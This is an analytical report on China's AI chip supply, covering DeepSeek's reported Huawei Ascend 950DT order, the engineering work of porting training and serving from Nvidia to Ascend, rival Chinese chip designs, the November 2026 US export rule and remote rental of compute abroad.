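DeepSeek wants the 950DTs for a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026). The site is in Ulanqab and could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. These details come from unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the project. It is unclear whether the company has signed a contract with Huawei.

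The company plans to use the chips only for inference, although Huawei also promotes the 950DT for training. Together, the chips would have the arithmetic speed of about 81,000 H100s and the memory speed of about 191,000. Even by arithmetic speed, they would amount to almost three times the highest estimate of DeepSeek's Nvidia fleet at the start of 2025. At 1.4 to 1.8 kilowatts each, they would need 220 to 290 megawatts, less than a third of the one gigawatt planned for the site.

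Huawei cannot deliver this many chips quickly. One of Bloomberg's sources said shortages of memory and other components would limit 950DT production to hundreds of thousands this year (Сизов, 2026, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, a Ukrainian version of the report). Epoch AI estimates 320,000, so DeepSeek's order alone would take half. Huawei also has to supply other customers, and the sources said the order could take more than a year to fill. DeepSeek has asked Chinese officials to press Huawei for faster delivery, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*.

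AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values the order at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip, which is probably too low. At the September price of 250,000 yuan, 160,000 cards would cost about $6 billion. Even at the prices Huawei was quoting two months earlier, they would have cost $4 billion to $5 billion. DeepSeek would need a very large discount to pay $2.56 billion, and Huawei has little reason to give one when it cannot meet demand.

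### A large share of a small supply

According to Huxiu, the research firm Bernstein forecasts that Huawei will have more than 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8%. Bloomberg also projected that Huawei would have about half by the end of the year. Nvidia had about 95% before the controls.

Huawei's share of the Chinese market can rise even as Chinese firms get less computing power overall. Suppose they buy 100 units of computing power a year, 90 from Nvidia and 10 from Huawei. If export controls cut Nvidia's sales to 8 units and Huawei doubles its own to 20, Huawei's share rises from 10% to 71%, but the total falls to 28 units.

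China's total has not fallen that far, but it is well below what firms would buy. If Huawei's expected $12 billion is just over half of the market, the total is under $24 billion, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang called China a $50 billion opportunity for 2026. He has an interest in making the lost sales look large, but Huawei's waiting lists and rising prices also point to unmet demand. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba have all ordered from Huawei while also seeking advanced chips abroad.

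The size of Chinese data centres shows the same shortage. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, used 170 megawatts and had cost $6.4 billion. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The world's largest site already had about Horinger's capacity in August 2024, and the record has since doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count.

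Epoch AI bases the Horinger estimate on satellite images, company statements and the size of the cooling equipment. It counts a building as operating when, for example, the images show its cooling fans turning, and assumes about 76% of the racks are occupied. The estimate could therefore be far off, but hardly by enough to close a fourteenfold gap.

An Ascend site in Ulanqab, which Epoch AI says ByteDance may be using, is larger than the one in Horinger. It has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, or some 156,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027. With 910Cs alone, that would take about 336,000 more chips, which is hard to reconcile with the HBM stockpile running out in 2026.

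Huawei is expanding Horinger too. Epoch AI expects one new building to bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026, and a second, with room for 100,000 Ascend 950DTs, to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. Huawei would be filling the second building and DeepSeek's with the same chip at about the same time.

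## Moving training and serving from Nvidia to Ascend

A firm must adapt its Nvidia programs before they will run on Ascend chips. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's CUDA platform, while Ascends need CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Engineers must replace the chip-specific parts of a program, check that the new version gives the same results, and learn how the new machines fail. Chinese firms have found the move much easier for serving than for training. By December 2026 DeepSeek was using Ascends to answer live users, but its one reported attempt to train a leading model on them, in 2025, had failed.

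### What engineers have to redo

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming toolkit that uses kernels to do the arithmetic. A kernel is a short routine that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, on a particular type of chip. Nvidia and outside programmers have been writing kernels for CUDA since 2007, but none of these kernels run on Ascend chips. CANN includes Huawei's own kernels for common operations, but a model with a new kind of layer needs new kernels.

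Kernels have to suit the chip to be fast. An Ascend core has a powerful unit for multiplying grids of numbers, a weaker one for simpler arithmetic, and an engine that fetches data from memory. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, measured how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro used these parts. During large multiplications, the multiplication unit was busy more than 90% of the time. But the kernels for sparse attention, DeepSeek's method of consulting only the relevant parts of a long text, took up about a quarter of the computing time and spent most of it finding and moving data.

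Engineers also have to replace Nvidia's communication library, which chips use to exchange results, with Huawei's HCCL. Communication took 52% of the time in the Shenzhen team's first training runs. Speed depends heavily on how much data crosses the slow links between servers. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at the state-owned operator China Telecom made training about 15% faster by first sending data between servers and then distributing it over the faster links inside each one.

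Older Ascends require further work because the 910B and 910C lack 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. A team that wants the speed and memory savings of 8-bit numbers has to use integers instead. Integers are evenly spaced, while floating-point numbers are packed more closely near zero, where most weights lie. Engineers must therefore choose a scale for the weights and test whether rounding has made the model worse. The newer Ascend 950 removes much of this work.

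Even with the same format, two chips can give different answers because they add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Training a model involves a huge number of these additions.

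China Telecom's engineers start with a tiny model on one chip of each type to find out whether a difference in results is harmless rounding or a mistake. If the results match, they add chips and layers until a difference appears, then compare the intermediate numbers. In one project, the two systems gave the same outputs but updated the weights differently because one software framework inconsistently applied a rule that shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

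Some problems are in the chip itself. Ascends slow down to save power when their tasks are very short, and China Telecom's model had so many short tasks that the chips slowed down during training. Changing the chips' built-in software made training on 4,096 of them 25% to 30% faster. Huawei employees co-wrote the report, and a customer without their help might never have found the cause.

### Why serving moves first

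A serving team starts with a finished model, so it can send the same questions to an Nvidia server and an Ascend server and compare the answers. Serving needs only the calculation that turns a prompt into an answer, while training needs a second set of kernels to work out how to correct each weight. A small error in serving spoils some answers, but in training it gets into the weights, and every later step builds on it.

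Hardware faults are also much more disruptive in training. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. A 16-chip server would then fail about every four months, and other servers could take over its users. A training cluster of 8,192 chips would fail every 5.3 hours, and all the chips would have to stop, because each step needs results from every one. If failures are *T* hours apart and a restart takes *R* hours, the cluster works for this share of the time:

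availability = *T* / (*T* + *R*)

The cluster would be working 64% of the time if a restart took three hours, and 97% if it took ten minutes. China Telecom cut recovery from three hours to minutes on a real cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910Cs and kept it available more than 96% of the time, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

### Serving results from Huawei and from a customer

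In June 2025 engineers from Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow published results for serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, on the CloudMatrix 384 supernode. Using 8-bit integers, each 910C could read 6,688 prompt tokens a second or write 1,943 tokens a second, with less than 50 milliseconds between one user's tokens. When they tightened that limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens a second, because each chip could serve fewer users at once. DeepSeek's H800s each computed about 4,026 prompt tokens a second, but that figure came from a live service, which is harder to run efficiently than a test.

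An ordinary customer had a much harder time. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes serving two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one machine with 16 Ascend 910s. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, used vLLM, a popular free program for serving models, with a plug-in for Ascend chips.

Yu had to make twelve changes to the plug-in's code before both versions worked. Some faults appeared only after the system had started normally and begun handling real requests, and one corrupted the answers without causing a crash. The chips also failed intermittently under load, so a separate program checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

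Both versions eventually gave correct results, and Yu concluded that engineering work costs more than the hardware. The test covered only one machine and one version of the software, and the models used features that Huawei's software supported poorly. Yu expects later releases to fix several of the faults. The experience still shows why Huawei's own results are a poor guide to what a small developer can achieve, since Huawei can rewrite any layer of its software and a customer often sees only an error code.

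### DeepSeek's software for Ascend

Huawei has tried to make switching easier by publishing more of its software. In September 2025 it promised to release all of CANN's kernels that month and other core components in December. In August 2026 it released part of its compiler and a version of Triton, a language for writing kernels, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. A Huawei engineer said at a MiniMax event that the company also gave vLLM the mechanism that lets chip makers add plug-ins, according to Chi and Xu (2026) in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, published by the state-owned Global Times.

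New DeepSeek models now run on Ascends soon after their release. Huawei's engineers and outside programmers quickly adapted V3.2-Exp in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported, and DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026 with "full support" from Huawei chips, according to *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026). But the account of faults that Yu published in July came from work with V4-Flash. Launch support usually means that a standard set-up works. Customers who combine features in other ways may still have to fix the software themselves.

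On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of the tools that it uses on Nvidia chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, list six of them:

- **TileLang** is a language for writing kernels. The programmer describes the work in blocks of data, and a compiler translates it for the chip.
- **DeepGEMM** multiplies grids of numbers.
- **DeepEP** moves tokens between the chips that hold a model's experts.
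- **FlashMLA** computes attention.
- **TileKernels** and **DeepSelect** supply further kernels.

Huxiu described the components as matching DeepSeek's Nvidia tools one for one. A developer whose model resembles DeepSeek's can now start from working code for the operations that are hardest to move, including some that caused Yu trouble. TileLang could save work in the long run, because programmers can change the compiler's target without rewriting every kernel, though they will still have to tune the kernels for each chip. Shan and Patel found that Ascend 950s vary in core count and memory size, so code that is fast on one may be slower on another.

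Huawei gets a leading developer to show that its chips work and help improve them, and DeepSeek gets computing power that it cannot buy from Nvidia. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". That may be true for DeepSeek, whose engineers can write their own kernels, but it is hard to reconcile with Yu's experience with older chips a few months earlier.

### Live traffic on the Ascend 950

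On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code that it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascends. It stated that the chips were already handling large volumes of user traffic, as described in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also released performance figures for its Ascend 950DTs, which the Chinese news site ifeng reported:

| Measure | Result |
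|---|---|
| Average prompt | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of prompt tokens with saved results | 97.2% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Writing speed for one user | 137.9 tokens a second |
| New prompt tokens read per card at full load | 26,030 a second |
| Revenue per card at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan an hour |

The short wait depends heavily on results saved from earlier requests. Users of AI agents repeatedly send the same long history with a little new text at the end, so only about 2,760 tokens of an average prompt are new. One card can read those in about 0.1 seconds, while reading the whole prompt without the saved results would take 3.8 seconds. DeepSeek also reported a reading speed of 929,600 tokens a second, which is the same measurement with the saved tokens included.

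The revenue figure suggests that serving on Ascends can be profitable. At the September price of 250,000 yuan, a 950DT earning 117.9 yuan an hour around the clock would earn back its purchase price in about 88 days. This estimate leaves out servers, electricity, staff and periods of low demand, so the real payback would take longer.

These figures are stronger evidence than Huawei's 2025 test because they come from a customer with paying users. However, *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they cover only two hours on one day. They also don't show how many Ascends DeepSeek was using or what share of its traffic the chips handled. DeepSeek also has an interest in good results because it wants Huawei to deliver more chips. Other firms can run the published code on their own machines to check its speed.

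### Huawei's own training runs

Training results usually include utilisation, which is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into calculations the model needs:

utilisation = operations the model needs per second / (number of chips × rated speed per chip)

The rest of the time goes to communication, memory transfers and waiting. *Pangu Ultra* (Huawei's Pangu team, 2025) reported utilisation of 52% for a model with 135 billion weights on 8,192 Ascends. The model was dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token, so most of the work was the large multiplications that suit an Ascend best.

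Much of the gain came from reducing idle time. The team used pipeline parallelism, as DeepSeek did for V3, with eight stages and 16 batches of data. Later stages wait for the first batch to arrive, and earlier ones wait at the end. With *p* stages and *n* batches, the idle share is:

idle share = (*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *n*) = 7 / 23 = 30%

The team then split each chip's part of the model into six smaller pieces so that later chips could start sooner. This cut the share of time chips sat idle to 6.8%.

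The team trained Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens. At about six operations per weight per token, that took roughly 1.1 × 10^25 operations, more than three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed. If the chips were 910Bs, as their 64 gigabytes of memory suggest, training took about 75 to 90 days.

The quality of the finished model is less certain. Huawei reported that the model performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1, but some of its scores are oddly uneven. The base model scored 99% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, where three rivals scored 85% to 89%. On DROP, a reading test, it scored 61% and they scored 81% to 89%. This may be because some test questions were in its training data.

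The same team then trained a sparse model, which uses only some of its experts for each token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports training 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascends. Utilisation was 30%, up from 18.9% in an earlier version on about 4,000 chips. To choose the model's shape, the team simulated about 10,000 designs and looked for the one that would run fastest on an Ascend 910B cluster.

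A utilisation of 30% is not especially low for a sparse model. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies that its H800s reached about a third of their rated 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did much of that work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so this figure somewhat overstates the H800s' utilisation. By Huawei's figures, then, Ascends reach about the same share of their rated speed as Nvidia's chips once specialists have tuned the software.

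### DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Ascends after Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working on using Ascends for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow links between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek did not confirm their account.

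Huawei had published its success with Pangu Ultra MoE only three months earlier. Huawei's engineers likely knew how to avoid the weak points in their own software, while DeepSeek kept running into them. The shape of the model probably does not explain the difference, because the design Huawei selected through simulation has the same number of layers and experts as DeepSeek-V3, with layers only 7% wider. Companies also tend to publish their successful runs, so Huawei's papers are weak evidence of how often training on Ascends fails.

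### Models trained by Huawei's customers

Two of the early customers had little choice, because the US had put the speech-recognition company iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025. iFlytek said in 2025 that work with Huawei had raised the 910B's efficiency in training reasoning models from about 20% of Nvidia's to nearly 80%. In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator it said was trained entirely on Ascends. It has about 16 billion weights, far fewer than a leading language model. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that by June more Chinese laboratories were trying to move early phases of training to domestic chips. But *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chip makers were still struggling with training.

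| Model | Weights | Ascend chips | Published efficiency | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 8,192 | 52% utilisation | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | about 6,000 | 30% utilisation | Huawei |
| TeleChat3 | 105 billion to 1.1 trillion | up to 8,192 | no utilisation figure | China Telecom and Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (post-training only) | 1.6 trillion | about 1,000 | 34% utilisation | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute |
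| Xing4.1 | 285 billion | 8,192 | 93% of Nvidia's efficiency | China Telecom |

The Shenzhen institute post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro for planning and scheduling problems. Post-training adapts a finished model to particular tasks and needs much less data than training from scratch. The institute's engineers raised utilisation from 12% to 34% by rewriting kernels and changing how they divided the work. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes what appears to be the same project and attributes the figure of 1,000 chips to the Shenzhen government. If Huawei did lead the team, the result did not come from an independent customer.

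China Telecom's Xing4.1, released in November 2026, is better evidence about training from scratch. It has 285 billion weights and uses about 17 billion for each token, according to the technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). The engineers designed it around the 910C. In their tests, a 45-layer version with wider experts trained about 10% faster than a 60-layer version because its matrix multiplications were larger. They also stopped dividing the layers among groups of chips, which increased training speed by another 16%.

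The team said on a livestream that the 910C at first reached 60% of the efficiency of equivalent Nvidia computing power, and 93% after tuning. 量子位, which reported this, helped host the livestream. These percentages seem to compare chips of equal rated speed. If so, a 910C would do about 73% as much training as an H100, because its rated 16-bit speed is 79% of the H100's. In an outside test, the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, Xing4.1 came third for coding and joint third for agent tasks.

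### How close Ascends are to training a leading model

Huawei's customers have enough raw computing power to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading model from 2024. At the Shenzhen team's 34% utilisation, the training would take about 3.4 million chip-hours on 910Cs, 23% more than DeepSeek used on H800s. A cluster the size of China Telecom's could finish in 17 days if it sustained that utilisation with eight times as many chips as the Shenzhen team used.

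Larger models can have problems that don't appear in smaller ones. China Telecom is now training a version of Xing4 with more than a trillion weights. At one point its measured training error was lower than the 285-billion-weight model's, yet it did worse on tests. The engineers traced this to small differences between the model's calculations in training and in inference, and had to make the two match layer by layer. Liu and colleagues had already reported training a model with 1.1 trillion weights on 8,192 Ascends in 2025, so completing a run of this size is probably easier than producing a good model.

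Meituan, a food-delivery company, has come closest to training a leading model without Nvidia. Udinmwen (2026) reports that its LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion weights and beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks. TechRadar, which published the report, presented LongCat-2.0 as proof that Huawei chips can train frontier-scale models. It is good evidence that they can train a model this large, but a few coding tests cannot show that the model matches the best American models overall.

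These models also do not show that China can make all the hardware for such a run. Many of the 910Cs in China Telecom's cluster may contain Taiwanese processors and Korean memory. A model trained on 950DTs with Chinese memory would be better evidence.

Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use its next 160,000 Ascends only for inference, which is more cautious than their forecast.

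## Chips from smaller Chinese makers and the cloud companies' own designs

Huawei cannot make enough Ascend chips, so China's largest cloud companies also buy from smaller Chinese designers, and some design their own. Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, took nearly 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, according to a Reuters report reprinted by ARY News, *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026). Most reported deals with the smaller suppliers are modest or will not deliver chips until 2027.

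### Why large buyers want several suppliers

Huawei sells chips to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and competes with all three in renting out computing power. While its Ascend chips are scarce, each one it sells to a rival is one fewer for its own cloud. A company that bought only from Huawei would let a competitor decide how fast it could grow and see from its orders how much it planned to expand. It would also have little protection against price rises like those of September 2026.

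Engineers have to repeat much of the work of moving from Nvidia to Ascend for every new type of chip they adopt. That work is easiest for serving finished models, so a buyer will usually try a new supplier's chips for that purpose first.

Designing a chip gives a firm more independence, but only a very large buyer can recover the cost. If the design costs *F*, a comparable chip on the market costs *p*, and making one costs *c*, the firm breaks even after this many chips:

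*n* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

Suppose a firm spends 3 billion yuan designing a chip. If it can make each one for 50,000 yuan instead of buying an Ascend 950PR for about 80,000, it breaks even at 100,000 chips. Alibaba could afford this, since its capital spending came to 50.5 billion yuan in the three months to September 2026, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Of the independent developers, perhaps only DeepSeek, which wants 160,000 Ascends, buys enough chips to break even.

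### Alibaba's Zhenwu chips

Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, designs the Zhenwu line. It launched the M890 in May 2026 and announced the V900, meant for both training and inference, on 22 September. Mass production of the V900 is due to start in the first quarter of 2027.

T-Head's specification sheet for the Zhenwu V900 lists 216 gigabytes of memory and links of 1,200 gigabytes a second, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). Huawei's Ascend 950DT has less memory, at 144 gigabytes, and can send 1,000 gigabytes a second. The V900's links may not be faster, because chip makers often add together the traffic in both directions. If T-Head did so, a V900 can send only 600 gigabytes a second.

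Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a single cluster could hold up to 500,000 V900s. That is a design limit, and Alibaba would struggle to reach it soon. A cluster that size would need as much memory as 750,000 Ascend 950DTs, more than twice as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If a V900 uses about as much power as a 950DT, the cluster would also draw 700 to 900 megawatts, at least four times as much as Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

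Alibaba's goal of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, reported in TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026), helps explain why it wants its own chip supply. At 1.4 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, that capacity could power 11 to 14 million accelerators if they used all of it, or seven to nine times Huawei's expected output for 2026.

### Whether the V900 is China's most powerful chip

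Wu called the V900 "the most powerful AI chip in China today", which would make it more powerful than the Nvidia H200s in Chinese data centres. He said this months before any customer could buy a V900. T-Head claimed only that the V900 has the most computing performance of any Chinese AI chip, according to *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026).

Outsiders cannot check even the narrower claim, because at the launch Alibaba gave no figure for the chip's arithmetic speed, not even a theoretical one (Downing, 2026, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*).

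T-Head also says the V900 has about three times the performance of the M890. The claim is hard to interpret without knowing which number formats the company compared. If it compared 4-bit arithmetic on the V900 with 8-bit arithmetic on the M890, the new chip would probably be only about 1.5 times as fast with numbers of the same length.

The evidence for Huawei's 950DT is much better because Huawei has published its rated speed and DeepSeek has measured its performance with live users. The V900 may be faster, but that claim deserves little confidence until T-Head publishes a speed and an outside customer tests the chip.

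### Baidu's Kunlun and Tencent's suppliers

Baidu's chip business, Kunlunxin, designs the Kunlun line and sells to Baidu's competitors. ARY News reported that Tencent was already a customer in June 2026 and that ByteDance was considering a purchase, but gave no quantities. Baidu is also a cloud rival, so Tencent still depends on competitors when it buys from Baidu, although a customer with two competing suppliers can bargain with both.

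Tencent also owns a stake in one of its suppliers, the Shanghai chip designer Enflame, so it can influence what Enflame designs and benefits if the company grows. Enflame has been looking for other large customers. Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that in June analysts named it among the smaller chip makers trying to win orders from ByteDance, along with Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Iluvatar CoreX.

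Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said in May that Chinese AI chips would become available in large quantities in the second half of 2026. Supply grew, but chip makers still raised prices sharply in September, which suggests that demand grew faster.

### ByteDance's many suppliers

ByteDance has spread its orders especially widely. By June 2026 Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, were its two main Chinese suppliers, and it was negotiating with several others.

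| Supplier or partner | Product | Reported quantity | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend accelerators | more than $5.6 billion worth in 2026 | committed |
| Cambricon | AI chips | none given | existing supplier, June 2026 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | mostly inference chips | at least 50,000 in 2026 | reports differ on whether ByteDance had already bought, June 2026 |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | AI chips | none given | under consideration, June 2026 |
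| Qualcomm | custom chip design | none given | in talks, June 2026 |
| MediaTek | custom data-centre chips | undisclosed | in advanced talks, October 2026 |

The Iluvatar order is large for the seller but small for ByteDance. Huatai Securities, a Chinese broker, expected Iluvatar's shipments to grow 139% in 2026, to more than 100,000 chips. ByteDance would take up to half of these, more than the roughly 42,000 chips Iluvatar shipped to all its customers in 2025. Until then the company had mainly supplied government projects. Chen (2026) wrote in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* that the deal could be one of the most significant commercial wins yet for China's AI chip industry.

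But Huatai put the average price of Iluvatar's inference chips at only 12,000 yuan. At that price, 50,000 of them would cost 600 million yuan (about $89 million), less than 2% of what ByteDance has committed to Huawei. The same money would buy 7,500 to 10,000 Ascend 950PRs. If price is a rough guide to usefulness, the order adds about as much capacity as 1% of Huawei's planned 950PR shipments for the year.

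Accounts of the deal also differ. On 15 June, Reuters' sources described talks whose details could still change. Three days later, Liu reported that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of the chips at a favourable price. Both accounts could be right if ByteDance had bought a first batch and was negotiating for more.

### ByteDance's own designs

ByteDance is also developing its own chips, though it has never publicly disclosed its progress. One is a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary programs and coordinates the accelerators. Coordination matters more as AI agents carry out tasks with many steps. ByteDance has used an early version since late 2025 and hopes to begin mass production of the next version in the second half of 2027, according to *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026). The company is working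 with Qualcomm, the American chip maker, to speed up development and help secure factory capacity.

Qualcomm and ByteDance were discussing video processors, with mass production planned by the end of 2026, according to a source cited in *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026). They had signed nothing by late June. ByteDance could use such chips for its video apps, but neither a video processor nor a CPU can replace the accelerators that train and run large models.

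ByteDance's talks with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, could lead to a larger supply of AI chips. A deal might make ByteDance the second-largest customer of MediaTek's custom chip business, after Google, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026). The companies had not finalized the deal by mid-October.

### What the designers depend on

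Chinese chip suppliers rely on many of the same companies for software, manufacturing and memory, so a buyer with five suppliers does not have five independent sources of chips.

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with specialised software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The US government blocked sales of this software to China for several weeks in mid-2025. A chip designer can keep using a version it already has, but it generally needs updated software and support to move to a newer manufacturing process.

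Companies that design chips for production in mainland China usually compete with Huawei for SMIC's production lines. If T-Head or Cambricon gets more of SMIC's output, Huawei gets less. A new supplier adds to China's total computing power only if SMIC expands, if the chip can be made on an older line with spare capacity, or if the design gets more computing power out of each wafer.

Memory is also scarce. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei's share of the stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) left about 2.6 million stacks for everyone else. That is enough for 325,000 chips that each use as much HBM as an Ascend 910C. Cambricon also raised its prices in September 2026, so buying from it did little to protect customers from the memory shortage.

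Packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, may become easier. According to Li's *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (2026), specialist firms and start-ups in China are now entering advanced packaging alongside the country's largest packaging companies. Better packaging lets a designer combine several smaller pieces of silicon into one chip, which partly makes up for SMIC's older technology, but it does not increase the supply of processors or memory.

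### The November 2026 rule and foreign factories

A Chinese designer could avoid the queue at SMIC by ordering from TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea, as long as its chip stayed below the American limits. But a manufacturer cannot always tell what a customer will do with its order. For example, TSMC made processors for Sophgo that ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip manufacturers to investigate their customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that the rule covers both the factories that build circuits on wafers and the outside companies that package and test chips. These companies must presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced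 process is a restricted AI chip for data centres. They need a licence to ship it unless they can overcome that presumption.

Until November 2026, they could do so in three ways, according to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closed two of them to designers from certain countries.

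| Way to overcome the presumption | Before 19 November 2026 | Now, for designers from the listed countries |
|---|---|---|
| The US government has approved or authorised the designer | open | open |
| The factory checks the chip itself | open | closed |
| A US-approved packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors | open | closed |

The listed countries include China, Russia, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The restriction applies if the designer or its ultimate parent company is located in one of them, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by opening a design office elsewhere.

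The rule is meant to stop a practice in which a Chinese investor sets up a company in South-East Asia, which splits an AI processor into chips small enough to pass the transistor test and orders them from a Korean or Taiwanese factory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so three chips just under the limit would together have more transistors than one H100. They would be less convenient to use because they would have to exchange data over slower links.

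The rule could also affect ByteDance's CPU and video processors, even though neither is an AI accelerator. If ByteDance has them made abroad with an advanced process and counts as their designer, the factory will need a licence unless the US government approves ByteDance, and approval seems unlikely. If Qualcomm or MediaTek counts as the designer, the new limits based on the designer's country would not apply, because neither company is based in a listed country. A deal in which MediaTek designs and sells a finished chip therefore looks safer than one in which Qualcomm only helps with ByteDance's design.

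A foreign partner would not give ByteDance access to the most powerful accelerators, because a MediaTek chip for ByteDance would still have to stay below the performance limits unless the US granted a licence.

The rule also affects companies with no connection to China. Small designers that lacked US approval were the main users of the two closed routes, according to 이, and a genuine start-up in Singapore now faces the same restriction as a Chinese front company. Samsung and five other Korean companies are among the 24 approved packaging companies worldwide, and may lose business. BIS argues that the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of firms that want to use advanced factories in third countries. Morrison Foerster notes that companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but it is already in force. Chinese designers that lose access to foreign factories will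 have to compete with Huawei for production capacity at SMIC.

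## Renting and building computing capacity abroad

Chinese firms can use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in other countries. The US government does not let Nvidia sell its Blackwell data-centre chips to Chinese companies, but a start-up in Shanghai could remotely use more than 2,000 of them in Indonesia. Such rentals were generally lawful until 19 November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for large amounts of rented capacity.

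### Why renting was lawful

The export rules applied to shipments, so they did not cover a Chinese customer who used chips in Malaysia over the internet, as the Chinese business magazine Caijing explains in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). An American company that buys chips for an American data centre does not export them, so Chinese firms could even rent chips inside the United States, according to Tan's Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026).

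The rules limited who could own the chips. BIS's default was to refuse licences for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, so ByteDance could not buy Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, for its own data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy B200s and rent them to ByteDance.

There was also no limit on how many chips a firm could rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) contrasts this with the H200 licences, which reportedly capped each customer at 75,000 chips.

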